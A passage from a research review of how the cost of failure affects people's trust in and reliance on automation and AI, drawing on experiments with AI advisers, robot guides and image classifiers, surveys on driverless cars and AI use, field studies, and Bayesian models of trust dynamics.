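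Higher pay had a similar effect in reasoning experiments without a machine. In Nairobi, 1,236 college students worked on problems that people often get wrong, for example by ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is. Very large payments made the students take 40 per cent longer but improved their answers only slightly or not at all.

*Raising the Stakes*, David Johnson's experiment on AI advice, varied the stakes through both a cash bonus and a fictional disease. Participants looked at pictures of invented creatures made of blocks and judged whether each had a bone disease. They judged 40 pictures alone, then the same pictures in a different order with recommendations from an AI that was right on 28 of them. For one group the disease was mild, and a bonus of £1.50 began to shrink if their accuracy fell below 75 per cent. For the other group it was life-threatening, and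 a bonus of £4.50 began to shrink below 90 per cent.

The 28 people in the high-stakes group took longer to decide than the 24 in the low-stakes group, but they were no more accurate. They were also more likely to give a wrong answer when the AI was wrong. Johnson had expected less trust at higher stakes, but the median trust rating at the end was the same in both groups (3.38). In an earlier version of the work, *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, Johnson (2025) describes the result as a loss of "healthy distrust". The ratings suggest that higher stakes changed how people used the advice more than what they thought of the AI.

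Time spent thinking seems to have helped only when little was at stake. *Raising the Stakes* includes an analysis of cases in which a participant had been right alone and the AI then gave the wrong answer. In the low-stakes group, people who took one standard deviation longer had about three times the odds of keeping their correct answer. In the high-stakes group, the statistical model's estimates imply that extra time made no difference. Johnson suggests that people who cannot tell whether their own judgement is sound may defer to the AI under pressure, perhaps because this lets them share the responsibility.

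There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The simple measure of overreliance counts every wrong answer that matched a wrong recommendation, including those the participant would have given anyway. When Johnson counted only people who had started with the right answer, the difference between the groups just missed significance (p = .054). Both groups also gave the importance of the diagnosis a median rating of 5 out of 5, so the life-threatening disease may not have felt more serious than the mild one. The high-stakes group also had a harder target as well as a larger bonus. Always following the AI would have scored 70 per cent, enough to keep part of the small bonus but none of the large one. The high-stakes group therefore had a stronger reason to question the AI, which makes their greater deference more surprising.

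### Robot guides in a maze

In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) asked people to choose whether to follow a robot before they had seen it do anything. The participants, recruited online, had to find their way out of a simulated office building, either alone or behind a robot guide. In one experiment, a quick exit earned a bonus of up to a dollar. In the other, the researchers asked people to act as they would in a real emergency and told them that they would survive only if they got out in time.

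In the opening round, 84.9 per cent of the 106 people playing for the bonus chose to follow the robot, compared with 69.8 per cent of the 129 in the imagined emergency. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large between groups of this size. Many participants in the emergency group said they were unwilling to let their survival depend on a machine.

The reliance threshold does not predict this difference. Participants playing for money had read that people typically earned about a dollar with a good robot, nothing with a bad one and about 50 cents without a robot. Participants in the emergency had read that people typically survived with a good robot and did not with a bad one, and that about half of those without a robot survived. In both cases, following the robot makes sense if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of being good. Caution should even have favoured the robot in the emergency,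 because going alone in a fire is also a gamble, while someone who goes alone for the bonus can expect about 50 cents.

So the emergency may have lowered people's estimate of the robot, or made them unwilling to depend on it however likely it was to succeed. But Robinette and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, which differed in more than the stakes. The emergency robot had signs and two waving arms. The emergency ended after 60 seconds, while the bonus shrank gradually and ran out after 90. People playing for money may also have been curious to see what the robot would do. About half said money was their main motivation, and the rest were divided between time and fun. The real stakes were arguably lower in the emergency, since those participants received a flat two dollars and could lose only an imaginary life.

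Everyone who followed the robot then saw it go straight to the exit, wander around before finding it, or stop in the wrong corner. Among people whose robot had been slow or had failed, 42 out of 60 followed it again in the next round when playing for the bonus, but only 31 out of 60 did so in the emergency. Yet about the same share of each group had lost trust in it. In the second round, about a quarter of the people playing for money followed a robot they did not say they trusted, compared with about an eighth of those in the emergency.

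This agrees with Chancey and colleagues' finding that trust guides behaviour more closely when people have something to lose. But the closer connection appeared only after people had experience with the robot. In the first round, the correlation between reported trust and following the robot was about the same in both experiments (.63 for the bonus and .66 for the emergency). People also reported their trust after the round, so even their first answer may reflect how the robot had performed.

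### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers created the cost.

| Source of the cost | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | An attack on a convoy | Any degree of harm is possible | Often changes the chance of harm too |
| Lost time | Repeating the experiment | The participant would really suffer it | Depends on the whole session, including tasks the machine does not do |
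| Lost money | 80 cents for each wrong answer | Has an exact size and can apply to each error | The sums are usually small |
| Simulated danger | A virtual fall from 70 metres | People feel it, and it can change severity alone | People know they are safe and get used to it |

What people could do instead of relying on the machine explains the results better than these differences do. Stories led to less reliance on automation in some cases and more in others. In the experiment by Sato and colleagues, threats of lost time made people feel strongly at risk but hardly changed their trust.

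In the virtual-reality experiment, people who doubted the aid could check it reliably by taking a few more readings. A higher cost of failure is a good reason to do so, and they did. Participants judging hotel reviews or sick creatures could fall back only on their own unreliable judgement, and their errors had consequences as serious as the machine's. It is therefore unsurprising that higher stakes did not reduce reliance in these tasks. This does not explain why people in Johnson's high-stakes group deferred more to an AI that was wrong, or why fewer people followed the robot in the emergency. Fear of blame and dread might explain these results, but neither experiment tested for them.

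#### Time pressure

Serious failures often happen when there is little time, and time pressure can itself increase reliance. Haduong and Smith found that people took about 30 seconds over each review without a limit but only about 20 under the 30-second limit, so they rushed more than they needed to. They also made poorer use of the AI's advice, especially when it came with a written explanation. One participant reported simply going along with the AI on the timed reviews.

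A deadline leaves people less time to check a machine's answer. A doctor in an emergency might therefore accept a diagnostic program's answer unchecked more often than a doctor in a quiet clinic, despite having more to lose and no more trust in the program. Comparing the two would then suggest that higher stakes increase reliance, when the difference was due to time pressure. The robot experiments mostly avoid this problem because people chose whether to use the robot before the clock started.

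#### Workload

A heavy workload also makes checking harder, so it could increase reliance without increasing trust. Pearson and colleagues cite work by Biros, Daly and Gunsch in which people with more to do relied more on automation. The students in Pearson and colleagues' own study trusted the map less when they reported a higher workload (a standardised association of −.25, p = .005). Pearson and colleagues suggest that deciding whether an automated tool deserves trust takes effort, which people avoid when they are busy.

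Both findings could be true, since the earlier one concerns reliance and the later one concerns trust. But answers to the workload questions in the convoy experiment were not very consistent with one another, perhaps because the questions covered physical effort, which hardly applies to clicking on a map. Sato and colleagues, who varied the difficulty of the task directly, found no overall effect on trust. They had set out to repeat an earlier experiment in which a heavier load did lower trust, and they suspected that its participants had nothing to lose by performing badly. Their results show that workload and cost can act together, though they do not settle the matter. A researcher who raises the stakes by adding alarms or extra tasks cannot tell whether workload or cost changed people's behaviour.

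#### Unequal information

When a person and a machine both give advice, each may have information the other lacks. Pearson and colleagues describe a 2002 collision between a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. The planes' automated systems told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The pilot who should have climbed instead followed an air traffic controller, who had told him to descend and apparently did not know where the other plane was heading.

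The pilot may have assumed that the controller could see everything the automated system could, and more, so his choice does not show that danger made him trust people more than machines. Participants in the convoy experiments also had to consider whether the human adviser had newer intelligence than the map. To isolate the effect of the stakes, a researcher would have to give the human and the machine the same information, have them offer the same reasons, and vary only the source of the advice and the cost of failure.

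### Costs known in advance and errors already seen

People can learn how serious a failure is by being told or by seeing one happen. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied both in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. In their study, 364 people worked with an AI system that sorted images, either as military operators looking for security threats or as social media moderators protecting children from harmful content. Participants learned from this setting, before they began, how much was at stake. Each person saw the system classify 14 images. It made no mistakes for some participants and one mistake for the rest, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Every mistake was a false alarm, and 117 other people had already judged which of these mistakes would be severe.

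Participants rated their trust in the system after the last image. The setting, military or social media, had no significant overall effect on the ratings, but the severity of the mistake did. Average trust was 3.03 out of 5 in the groups assigned to severe mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones (p = .039). One person who distrusted the system explained that it had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one". Ratings were lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last. People who saw a severe mistake at the start then saw the system get the next 13 images right, and some changed their minds about it.

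The effect of severity is small. Freel and colleagues report that it accounts for 4 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in trust, but their test statistic implies a figure closer to 1 per cent. The evidence that people judged the military and social media systems by different standards is weak. Freel and colleagues conclude that people were less forgiving in the military setting, because the differences between individual groups were significant only there. But the setting did not significantly alter the effects of severity or timing in the overall analysis.

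A severe mistake can lower trust for a reason unrelated to its cost. Someone who sees the system flag an obviously innocent object as a threat may conclude that it is bad at recognising objects. The people who judged the images in advance rated how severe each mistake would be, not how easily a competent system could have avoided it. Freel and colleagues also define trust as an intention to accept vulnerability, and that intention can fall, more or less by definition, as mistakes become more harmful.

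A newcomer knows the setting but has not seen any mistakes, so the result for the setting is more relevant to prior trust. It is not a direct test, because participants gave their ratings only after watching the system classify 14 images, and its accuracy may have outweighed their initial views. The evidence is divided even for mistakes that people have seen, since Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova found no effect of severity.

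## Surveys and records of systems in use

In most experiments with a working machine, people rate it after they have watched it perform. Surveys can reach people who have not seen the machine work, which is almost everyone in the case of driverless cars. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, questioned 5,119 adults in February 2026. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 93 per cent had never ridden in one. Of the whole sample, 71 per cent said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable in a driverless car, and only 7 per cent said extremely or very comfortable.

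The timing suits a study of prior trust, but comfort is not the same as trust. Suppose someone expects a driverless car to finish 999 trips out of 1,000 without a serious crash. That success rate would be high for most machines, but the person would still have good reason not to ride in the car, because human drivers crash far less often. People could be uncomfortable because they have a low opinion of the car or because the cost of failure is high. Pew asked about only one use of the car, so its figures can't show which matters more.

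### Riders and non-riders

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea. In Pew's survey, 40 per cent of them said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of people who had never tried it. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* found a similar gap among 8,567 American adults surveyed in February and March 2026. Among past riders, 72 per cent said they would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 per cent of others. These percentages are higher than Pew's partly because they include people who were only "somewhat comfortable".

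A ride may well reassure people, but riders also chose to ride, and people who dreaded the experience presumably stayed away. In Batur and Pendyala's figures, about 7 per cent of adults had ridden and about 25 per cent felt comfortable. About 5 per cent of adults had ridden and felt comfortable, while about 2 per cent had ridden and did not. This means that about one in five comfortable people had taken a ride, compared with roughly one in forty of the others. If comfortable people were about eight times as likely to try a driverless car, the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders would appear even if riding changed nobody's mind.

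A difference that large is plausible. In the same survey, people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education, and adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely as those over 64. Riding probably reassures some people, since Kraus et al. found that trust rose during a first drive in an automated car, but a survey that questions each person once can't show how many people it reassures.

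Self-selection also makes it harder to interpret the answers of people who have never ridden in a driverless car. Prior trust matters most in people who are about to use a machine, and they are not a random sample of the public. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo offers driverless taxis, and 5 per cent of them had recently used such a service. The next resident to book a first ride probably already thinks fairly well of the cars, so their prior trust is likely to be above the average for non-riders. That average is a better guide to people who get no choice, such as commuters whose bus company switches to driverless buses.

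Batur and Pendyala also found that riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. But about three quarters of both groups wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. Even people who think faults are rare can reasonably want this, because a manual override can stop a fault from becoming a crash.

### What the car is carrying

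In January 2019, the American Automobile Association (AAA) interviewed 1,008 adults by telephone and asked about uses of self-driving vehicles with different stakes. AAA (2019) reports that 53 per cent of drivers would be comfortable with fully self-driving vehicles as people movers at airports and theme parks, and 44 per cent with using them to deliver food or packages. Only 19 per cent would be comfortable using them to transport their children or loved ones.

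The share of people comfortable with the technology was 25 percentage points lower for transporting children than for deliveries. A delivery van and a family car could run the same software on the same roads, so a crash would be about equally likely in each, but a crash in the family car might kill a child rather than ruin a meal. The drop therefore suggests that the cost of failure strongly affects what people will let a machine do. AAA asked about comfort with each use, not the chance of a crash, so the result does not show that people think the software drives worse with a child on board.

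Even this comparison is imperfect, because some people may have pictured a small delivery robot on the pavement, and a full-sized delivery van can still hit somebody else's child. People movers are even harder to compare with family cars. AAA described them as slow vehicles for short distances, and low speed makes an accident less likely as well as less harmful.

AAA (2020) later asked Americans what would make them feel safer in a self-driving car. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent said they would feel safer if they could take over when something went wrong, and 69 per cent if there were a human backup driver. Fewer said that rigorous testing (47 per cent) or seeing or trying a demonstration (42 per cent) would help. People were therefore more interested in being able to deal with a failure than in evidence that failures are rare. Test results may also reassure people less than being able to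 take over if they doubt whoever ran the tests.

#### Trust at different levels of automation

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity founded by AAA, has asked drivers how much they would trust a vehicle to avoid a crash, which is closer to measuring trust as an attitude. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) covers seven yearly surveys, the last with 1,992 drivers. The questions concern levels of automation from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car controls its steering and speed while the driver remains in charge. A Level 4 car drives itself under some conditions, and a Level 5 car does so anywhere and at any time. Drivers' trust in Level 2 rose over the period, while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

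In 2025, 47.2 per cent of drivers were very or extremely concerned that Level 2 technology might malfunction, compared with 80.6 per cent for Level 5. The cost of failure could explain the difference, because a malfunction is likely to do more damage when nobody is ready to take over. But Level 5 technology also performs a harder task, with more opportunities to go wrong. Drivers' ratings of their concern don't show how much each reason contributes.

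Drivers were most comfortable with Level 5 automation in subways and trains, where their comfort rose while it fell for cars, taxis and buses. If people judged machines by the worst accident they could cause, they would be more nervous about a train with hundreds of passengers than about a car. They may think a train's job is easier because it runs on a track, or know that some cities already have driverless metros. People outside the United States are also wary of driverless cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reports that 73 per cent of Britons were uneasy about them, making Britons the most wary of the eight countries.

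Drivers could not have lost trust in Level 5 cars by owning one, because none were on sale during these years. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety points to news coverage of robotaxis that passed stopped school buses and drove through active police scenes. If that is right, failures that people have only heard about can lower prior trust. The foundation also compared the answers of 316 drivers who took part both early and late in the period. Of those who had first preferred Level 5, 57.1 per cent later chose a lower level. This is limited evidence of lost trust, because drivers who started at the top of the scale could move only down, and almost half of those who started at Level 0 moved up.

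AAA's own annual survey shows a less steady trend. The share of American drivers who would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle was 15 per cent in 2022, according to Kelley Blue Book, and rose from 9 per cent in 2024 to 13 per cent in 2025, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. The 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, so these changes may only reflect sampling error. It also found that 53 per cent would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

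The foundation showed its respondents a video about the levels of vehicle automation, then analysed only the answers of licensed drivers who reported at least some understanding of the subject. This makes the answers better informed but leaves out the people who know least, whose prior trust should depend most on their general propensity to trust machines.

### Wary users of AI

Complete newcomers to AI software are even harder to find. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. Two thirds intentionally used AI at least every few months, and only a fifth never did. Even they had probably used an email filter or search engine that relies on AI, and some may have avoided AI tools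 because they already distrusted them.

The same survey classes 54 per cent of people as wary about trusting AI systems, including those who were merely unsure. People doubted AI's safety and security more than its ability to produce helpful output. Much of the public therefore uses AI without being confident in it, which is reasonable if they keep to tasks where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. But two thirds of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. The figures do not show what those employees left unchecked, and someone who never checks the wording of an AI's email may still read every line of a contract it drafts.

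Trust in AI and use of it rise together across countries. In emerging economies 57 per cent of people trust AI and 80 per cent use it regularly, compared with 39 and 58 per cent in advanced economies. Using AI could build trust, or trust could lead people to use it. Training may also contribute to both, since 50 per cent of people in emerging economies have had some AI training, compared with 32 per cent in advanced ones.

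In the survey, Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to answer questions about one of four subjects: AI that generates text and images, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote, or AI in general. Because people did not choose their subject, comparisons between these uses of AI are free of self-selection.

Respondents were randomly assigned to these uses, but the uses differ in more than the cost of failure. Healthcare AI was described as a tool that doctors use to inform their decisions, so a doctor could catch its errors before they reached the patient. A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home has no such protection. Higher trust in healthcare AI than in AI that generates text, despite the higher stakes, could therefore reflect trust in doctors. In hiring, an applicant and a manager would also lose different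 things if the program made a mistake, so the answer might depend on which of them the respondent imagined being.

#### Software developers

Programmers have used AI tools more and more while trusting them less. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, asks about both in a yearly survey. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025. The share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

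The opposite trends make sense if developers can test the code before any customer depends on it, because a tool that is often wrong can then still save time. ADTmag (2026) reports that the 2025 survey had 49,009 responses and that 47.1 per cent of respondents used AI tools daily. Three quarters said they would still ask a person for help when they did not trust an AI's answer. The overall trust figure does not distinguish between code for a hobby website and code for a hospital, so it can't show whether developers trust the tools less when a bug would be more serious.

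The survey is also a poor guide to prior trust, because most respondents already use the tools. They don't represent developers in general either, since frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, as Our World in Data notes. People who stopped visiting because they now ask an AI are probably less likely to take part, which could make average trust lower in the survey than among all developers. Comparisons between earlier editions and Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which had 30,903 responses, need care because the wording changed. According to Our World in Data, the 2026 edition asked about AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work, while earlier editions asked about AI tools in their development process.

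### Medicine, language and dating

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports a survey experiment whose result doesn't fit a simple effect of stakes. The 1,491 participants came from a panel that represents American adults. About half read three short texts about AI, which described language models such as GPT-4, a program that detects cervical cancer in images, and companion chatbots such as Replika. The others read about non-AI scientific advances in the same three areas: how babies learn language, a possible treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of romantic love.

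After each text, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they trusted the advance, based on the information provided. They also rated how well they understood it, how much it could benefit humanity, and how afraid and how excited it made them. Participants trusted the AI advances less in all three areas. The table gives the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings varied.

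| Area | How much less people trusted the AI advance | Share of the gap associated with the four other ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.23 | about 90% |
| Language | 0.75 | 46% |
| Dating | 1.22 | 64% |

The gap was smallest in medicine, where it should have been largest if higher stakes made people more suspicious of AI. Nikolova and Angrisani conclude that people trust AI more in medicine than in areas where less is at stake, but the gaps alone don't establish this. Suppose people rated their trust in medical AI at 3.0 on average and in the other cancer treatment at 3.2, but rated language models 3.5 and the research on babies 4.2. The gap would be smaller in medicine even though people trusted medical AI less than language models.

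The texts also differed in ways that could have produced the pattern. Both medical texts described something that might one day help patients, and researchers had tested the ovarian cancer treatment only on cells and mice. The dating texts had much less in common, because one described a product that talks to lonely people and the other a finding about hormones. Nobody has to rely on a finding about hormones, so it is easy to trust. The wide gap in dating may therefore reflect how people feel about artificial companions more than how little they have to lose.

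Participants also read that the cancer program had missed fewer cases in clinical trials than conventional methods, while the text about companion chatbots gave no measure of how well they worked. Missing a cancer is harmful whether a program or a person reads the image, so participants who believed the text had a good reason to prefer the program even for a serious task.

Fear accounted for more of the gap in language than any of the other three ratings, but for only 0.017 of the 0.227 standard deviations in medicine, where excitement accounted for the most. This counts against the idea that people distrust AI in medicine because they fear the consequences of an error. But cancer is frightening whichever text a person reads, and comparing the two groups cancels out any fear they share. Participants also gave all their ratings together, so people who distrusted an advance for some other reason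 may have reported less excitement as a result.

The medical gap also came mostly from women, who trusted the AI advance about 0.35 standard deviations less than the other one. Among men the difference was only 0.03. Nikolova and Angrisani looked for this difference after the experiment, so another study would need to confirm it. Men can't get cervical cancer, the disease in the text, so they may have found it easier to see the program as just clever technology.

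### On the road

Records of people using real machines avoid some of the problems with imagined uses, because a failure could hurt the people involved. Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla on public roads near Delft and Rotterdam. The car could keep its distance from the vehicle ahead and help with the steering, but the driver had to keep steering too. Eighteen of the participants had used adaptive cruise control before. Every 40 seconds, an experimenter in the back seat asked the participants how much they trusted the situation and, when the automation was on, how much they trusted the automation.

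Trust in the automation averaged 65.4 per cent of the scale and did not depend on driving conditions. But after the drive, participants said they would be less comfortable using it in unstable traffic or on roundabouts than on quiet or congested highways. They appear to have had one overall opinion of the automation but were selective about where they would use it. Similarly, in the experiment with virtual falls, people checked an aid more carefully at a greater height but did not trust it less.

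The resemblance may be partly due to the instructions. The researchers encouraged drivers not to use the automation on roundabouts, so few of the trust ratings could come from where it was most likely to perform poorly. Roundabouts differ from highways mainly in how hard they are for the automation to handle. A crash at highway speed would probably be worse than one on a roundabout, so if people had chosen where to use the automation based on the cost of failure, they might have preferred the roundabout.

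The drivers also overruled the lane-centring system 3.1 times a minute and kept a foot on or above the pedals for 65.8 per cent of the time that cruise control was on. This behaviour alone might suggest that they hardly trusted the automation, even though their ratings might suggest otherwise. The car could not stay in its lane without the driver's help, which explains some of the difference.

The study did measure the twelve newcomers' prior trust, using the questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, which participants filled in before setting off. But comparing twelve newcomers with eighteen experienced drivers can reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation or more. The groups had also formed before the study began. Drivers who had tried cruise control and hated it may have avoided it since and been less inclined to volunteer. An early AAA survey has the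 same weakness. Automotive Fleet reports that drivers whose cars had semi-autonomous features were 75 per cent more likely to trust the technology than drivers without them, but many of those with the features had presumably chosen to buy them.

The order of the drives was not fully random. Two newcomers seemed anxious when entering the highway, so the researchers had them drive manually first. As a result, two of the people most likely to distrust the automation had extra time to calm down before they used it.

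### Soldiers and robotic combat vehicles

People may be slow to hand over tasks to a new machine even after training. Brewer, Baker and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied crews at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. The crews worked with a crewed vehicle and an armed uncrewed one in exercises that included live fire. They often achieved qualifying gunnery scores, but despite substantial training they did many tasks by hand, were slow to take up the technology, and reported low to moderate trust.

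The study did not include a harmless version of the same tasks for comparison, so we cannot tell whether the danger of live weapons made the soldiers reluctant to use the system. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the soldiers held back because the technology was at an early stage of development and completely new to them. An unfinished system may be slow or unreliable, which would make doing the work by hand sensible at any level of risk. Soldiers under assessment also have a reason to use the method they know best. The measures of trust covered the whole team, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a soldier doubted the machine. The soldiers had also trained with the system, so their reluctance may have come from what they saw it do.

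Self-selection is probably less of a problem here than with driverless taxis, since soldiers usually don't choose their equipment. The same is true of F-16 pilots whose jets have an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which takes control when the jet is about to fly into the ground. Their trust in it would still be hard to relate to the cost of failure. If the system fails to act, the pilot may die, and if it acts unnecessarily, it may interrupt a manoeuvre at a dangerous moment. Pilots could worry about either failure, and no low-stakes version of the system exists for comparison.

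### What a useful record would contain

Coding agents, AI programs that write and run software for a user, could provide better evidence. Many ask permission before they act, and users can often choose to let them continue without asking. A log of these choices shows reliance directly, including in a person's first session. But an average over all actions would hide how the severity of a possible failure affects reliance, because reading a file is harmless, while deleting a customer database may be impossible to undo.

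Comparing new users with experienced ones would not solve this problem. Experienced users might approve more because they had come to trust the agent, because cautious people had given up on it, or because they had learned to use it where mistakes are easy to reverse. A researcher would need to follow the same people from their first session and sort the actions by how much damage they could do. Even then, people might refuse the dangerous actions because they expect the agent to be worse at them. The best study would compare the same command on a test copy of a database and on the live one, since the command is equally difficult on both and only the damage a mistake could do differs.

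## Models of how long the starting level lasts

As people use a machine, their trust comes to depend less on what they expected and more on how well it has worked. How long this takes depends on how firmly they held their first opinion and on whether they let the machine act at all. Researchers can use mathematical models of this process to calculate how many successes a doubtful newcomer would have to see before relying on a machine.

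### Prior trust as imaginary experience

A newcomer might guess that a robot arm will carry 60 per cent of objects safely, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 50 or 70. The Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, can describe this uncertain estimate with the same counts of imaginary successes (α) and failures (β) that Biswas and colleagues used. The total of the two counts, n, is the weight of the estimate. A newcomer with an estimate of 0.6 and a weight of 10 has an α of 6 and a β of 4, as if they had watched the arm succeed six times and fail four times.

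Each real success adds one to α, so after k successes in a row the newcomer's estimate is (6 + k)/(10 + k). It reaches 0.75 after six successes, when it equals 12/16. The same newcomer would need sixty successes if the weight were 100, and two if it were 2.

Someone who starts at an estimate m with weight n reaches a higher figure t after n(t − m)/(1 − t) successes in a row. If t is the reliance threshold, a higher cost of failure raises t and makes the starting level matter for longer, even though it doesn't change the prior itself. The newcomer at 0.6 with a weight of 10 needs six successes to reach a threshold of 0.75, thirty to reach 0.9 and 390 to reach 0.99. Recovering from a failure also takes longer when the loss is larger. Someone exactly at the threshold needs L/G successes to get back to it after one failure, where L is the loss from a failure and G the gain from a success. A low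 first opinion can therefore keep people away from a dangerous machine for much longer than from a harmless one, even if their first opinion of both is the same.

Biswas and colleagues found that people updated only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, so real people would probably need about twice as many successes.

### Fitting the model to people

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a version of this model in which successes and failures can have different weights. Each success adds w<sub>s</sub> to α, and each failure adds w<sub>f</sub> to β. The model describes each person by these two weights and the starting values of α and β.

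The researchers tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. An automatic detector helped them and was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model predicted each person's remaining ratings from their first ten, every tenth rating after that, and the pattern among the other 38 people. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models that Guo and Yang had adapted to use the same information.

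The fitted starting values were mostly favourable, with α larger than β, and for most people a failure counted for more than a success. This asymmetry affects where trust ends up. If the machine succeeds at a constant rate r, trust settles at

rw<sub>s</sub> / (rw<sub>s</sub> + (1 − r)w<sub>f</sub>).

Trust in a machine that succeeds 90 per cent of the time settles at about 0.78 when w<sub>s</sub> is 20 and w<sub>f</sub> is 50, the values Guo and Yang use as an illustration. The starting values do not appear in the formula, so in this model prior trust eventually stops mattering.

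But the starting level still mattered for some participants after 100 trials. Guo and Yang sorted the participants by how well the model predicted their trust ratings and how low those ratings were, and found three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" had trust that followed the detector's record and then settled. "Oscillators" had trust that kept swinging up and down. "Disbelievers" had little trust throughout, and four people gave very low ratings almost every time.

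A disbeliever could have a very heavy prior. Someone who starts at 0.05 with a weight of 10,000 would only reach about 0.06 after seeing ninety successes and ten failures. A disbeliever may also have decided that the detector's record was irrelevant, or used the rating scale in their own way. The ratings aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and with only 39 people, the groups may not reappear in another sample. The starting values are also not direct measurements of prior trust, because participants had practised with the detector before the first rating and the model estimates the starting values from what they reported afterwards.

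Other models imply that the starting level never stops affecting trust. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes one by Akash and colleagues in which trust moves after each trial towards the person's latest experience, their past trust, and a fixed expectation they brought with them. In the long run, trust settles between experience and expectation. If experience supports a trust level of 0.9, the expectation is 0.5, and experience has four times the weight, trust settles at 0.82.

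Some evidence supports a lasting influence of this kind, at least over a short session. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured 75 people's propensity to trust machines, then had them do 40 trials of a picture-recognition task with an automated aid. People who scored 10 points higher for propensity, on a 100-point scale, trusted an equally reliable aid about 4.5 points more after the last trial. The 40 trials took most participants about nine minutes, so the difference might have faded with longer use.

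### Clearing the table

The study of a table-clearing robot arm shows more clearly how belief and the cost of failure combine. Chen and colleagues told participants in advance how many points each outcome was worth. Stepping in to pick up the object by hand always earned zero points, so the payoffs for success and failure determine the reliance threshold.

| Object | Arm succeeds | Arm fails | Reliance threshold | Chance of letting the arm continue, for someone who thinks it succeeds 60% of the time |
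|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0.75 | 14% |

The last column comes from the researchers' model of behaviour, in which the chance of stepping in changes gradually around the threshold. A person who expects an average of V points from letting the arm continue does so with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−V</sup>). At the threshold V is zero, so the model predicts that people step in half the time.

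In the full model, the belief about each object depends on a single trust score from 1 to 7. The curve relating the two can differ between objects. Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the arm online. Participants rated their trust before the arm moved and again after each object. In one round of data collection the arm always succeeded, and in another it often failed.

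People stepped in most often for the glass and least often for the bottles. Even those with little trust usually let the arm take a bottle, but people tended to step in for the glass unless their trust was high. Adding trust to the model improved its fit only slightly (the log-likelihood rose from −156.40 to −153.37), even though the larger model had at least three more parameters. That improvement would probably not be significant on a conventional test, so these data are weak evidence that trust predicts much once the object is known.

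#### Bottles first

The researchers then compared two robots that never failed. One ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass, then the can and finally the bottles. The other used the model to plan ahead, so it started with the bottles, which hardly anyone minded it taking, and left the glass until last.

Among 201 online participants, those whose robot started with the bottles stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. Among 20 people who sat opposite a real robot in the laboratory, nobody in the bottles-first group stepped in for the can, and that group stepped in 71 per cent less often for the glass. The bottles-first teams also scored more points online (p = .006) and in the laboratory (p = .004). The laboratory groups had only ten people each, so the size of the effect there is very uncertain.

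Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than late ones, so people who let the robot that started with the glass take it gained a lot of trust, which offset the lack of gain among those who stepped in. Leaving the glass until later may have helped because people already trusted the robot somewhat by then, rather than because they ended up trusting it more.

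The Beta model shows why this might work for some newcomers and not others. Someone who starts at 0.6 with a weight of 10 has an estimate of 0.69 after the arm succeeds with three bottles, just high enough to let it take the can. Success with the can raises the estimate to 0.71, still too low to let the arm take the glass. With a weight of 5, the same four successes raise the estimate to 0.78, and the person lets the arm take the glass.

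#### Whether bottles are evidence about glasses

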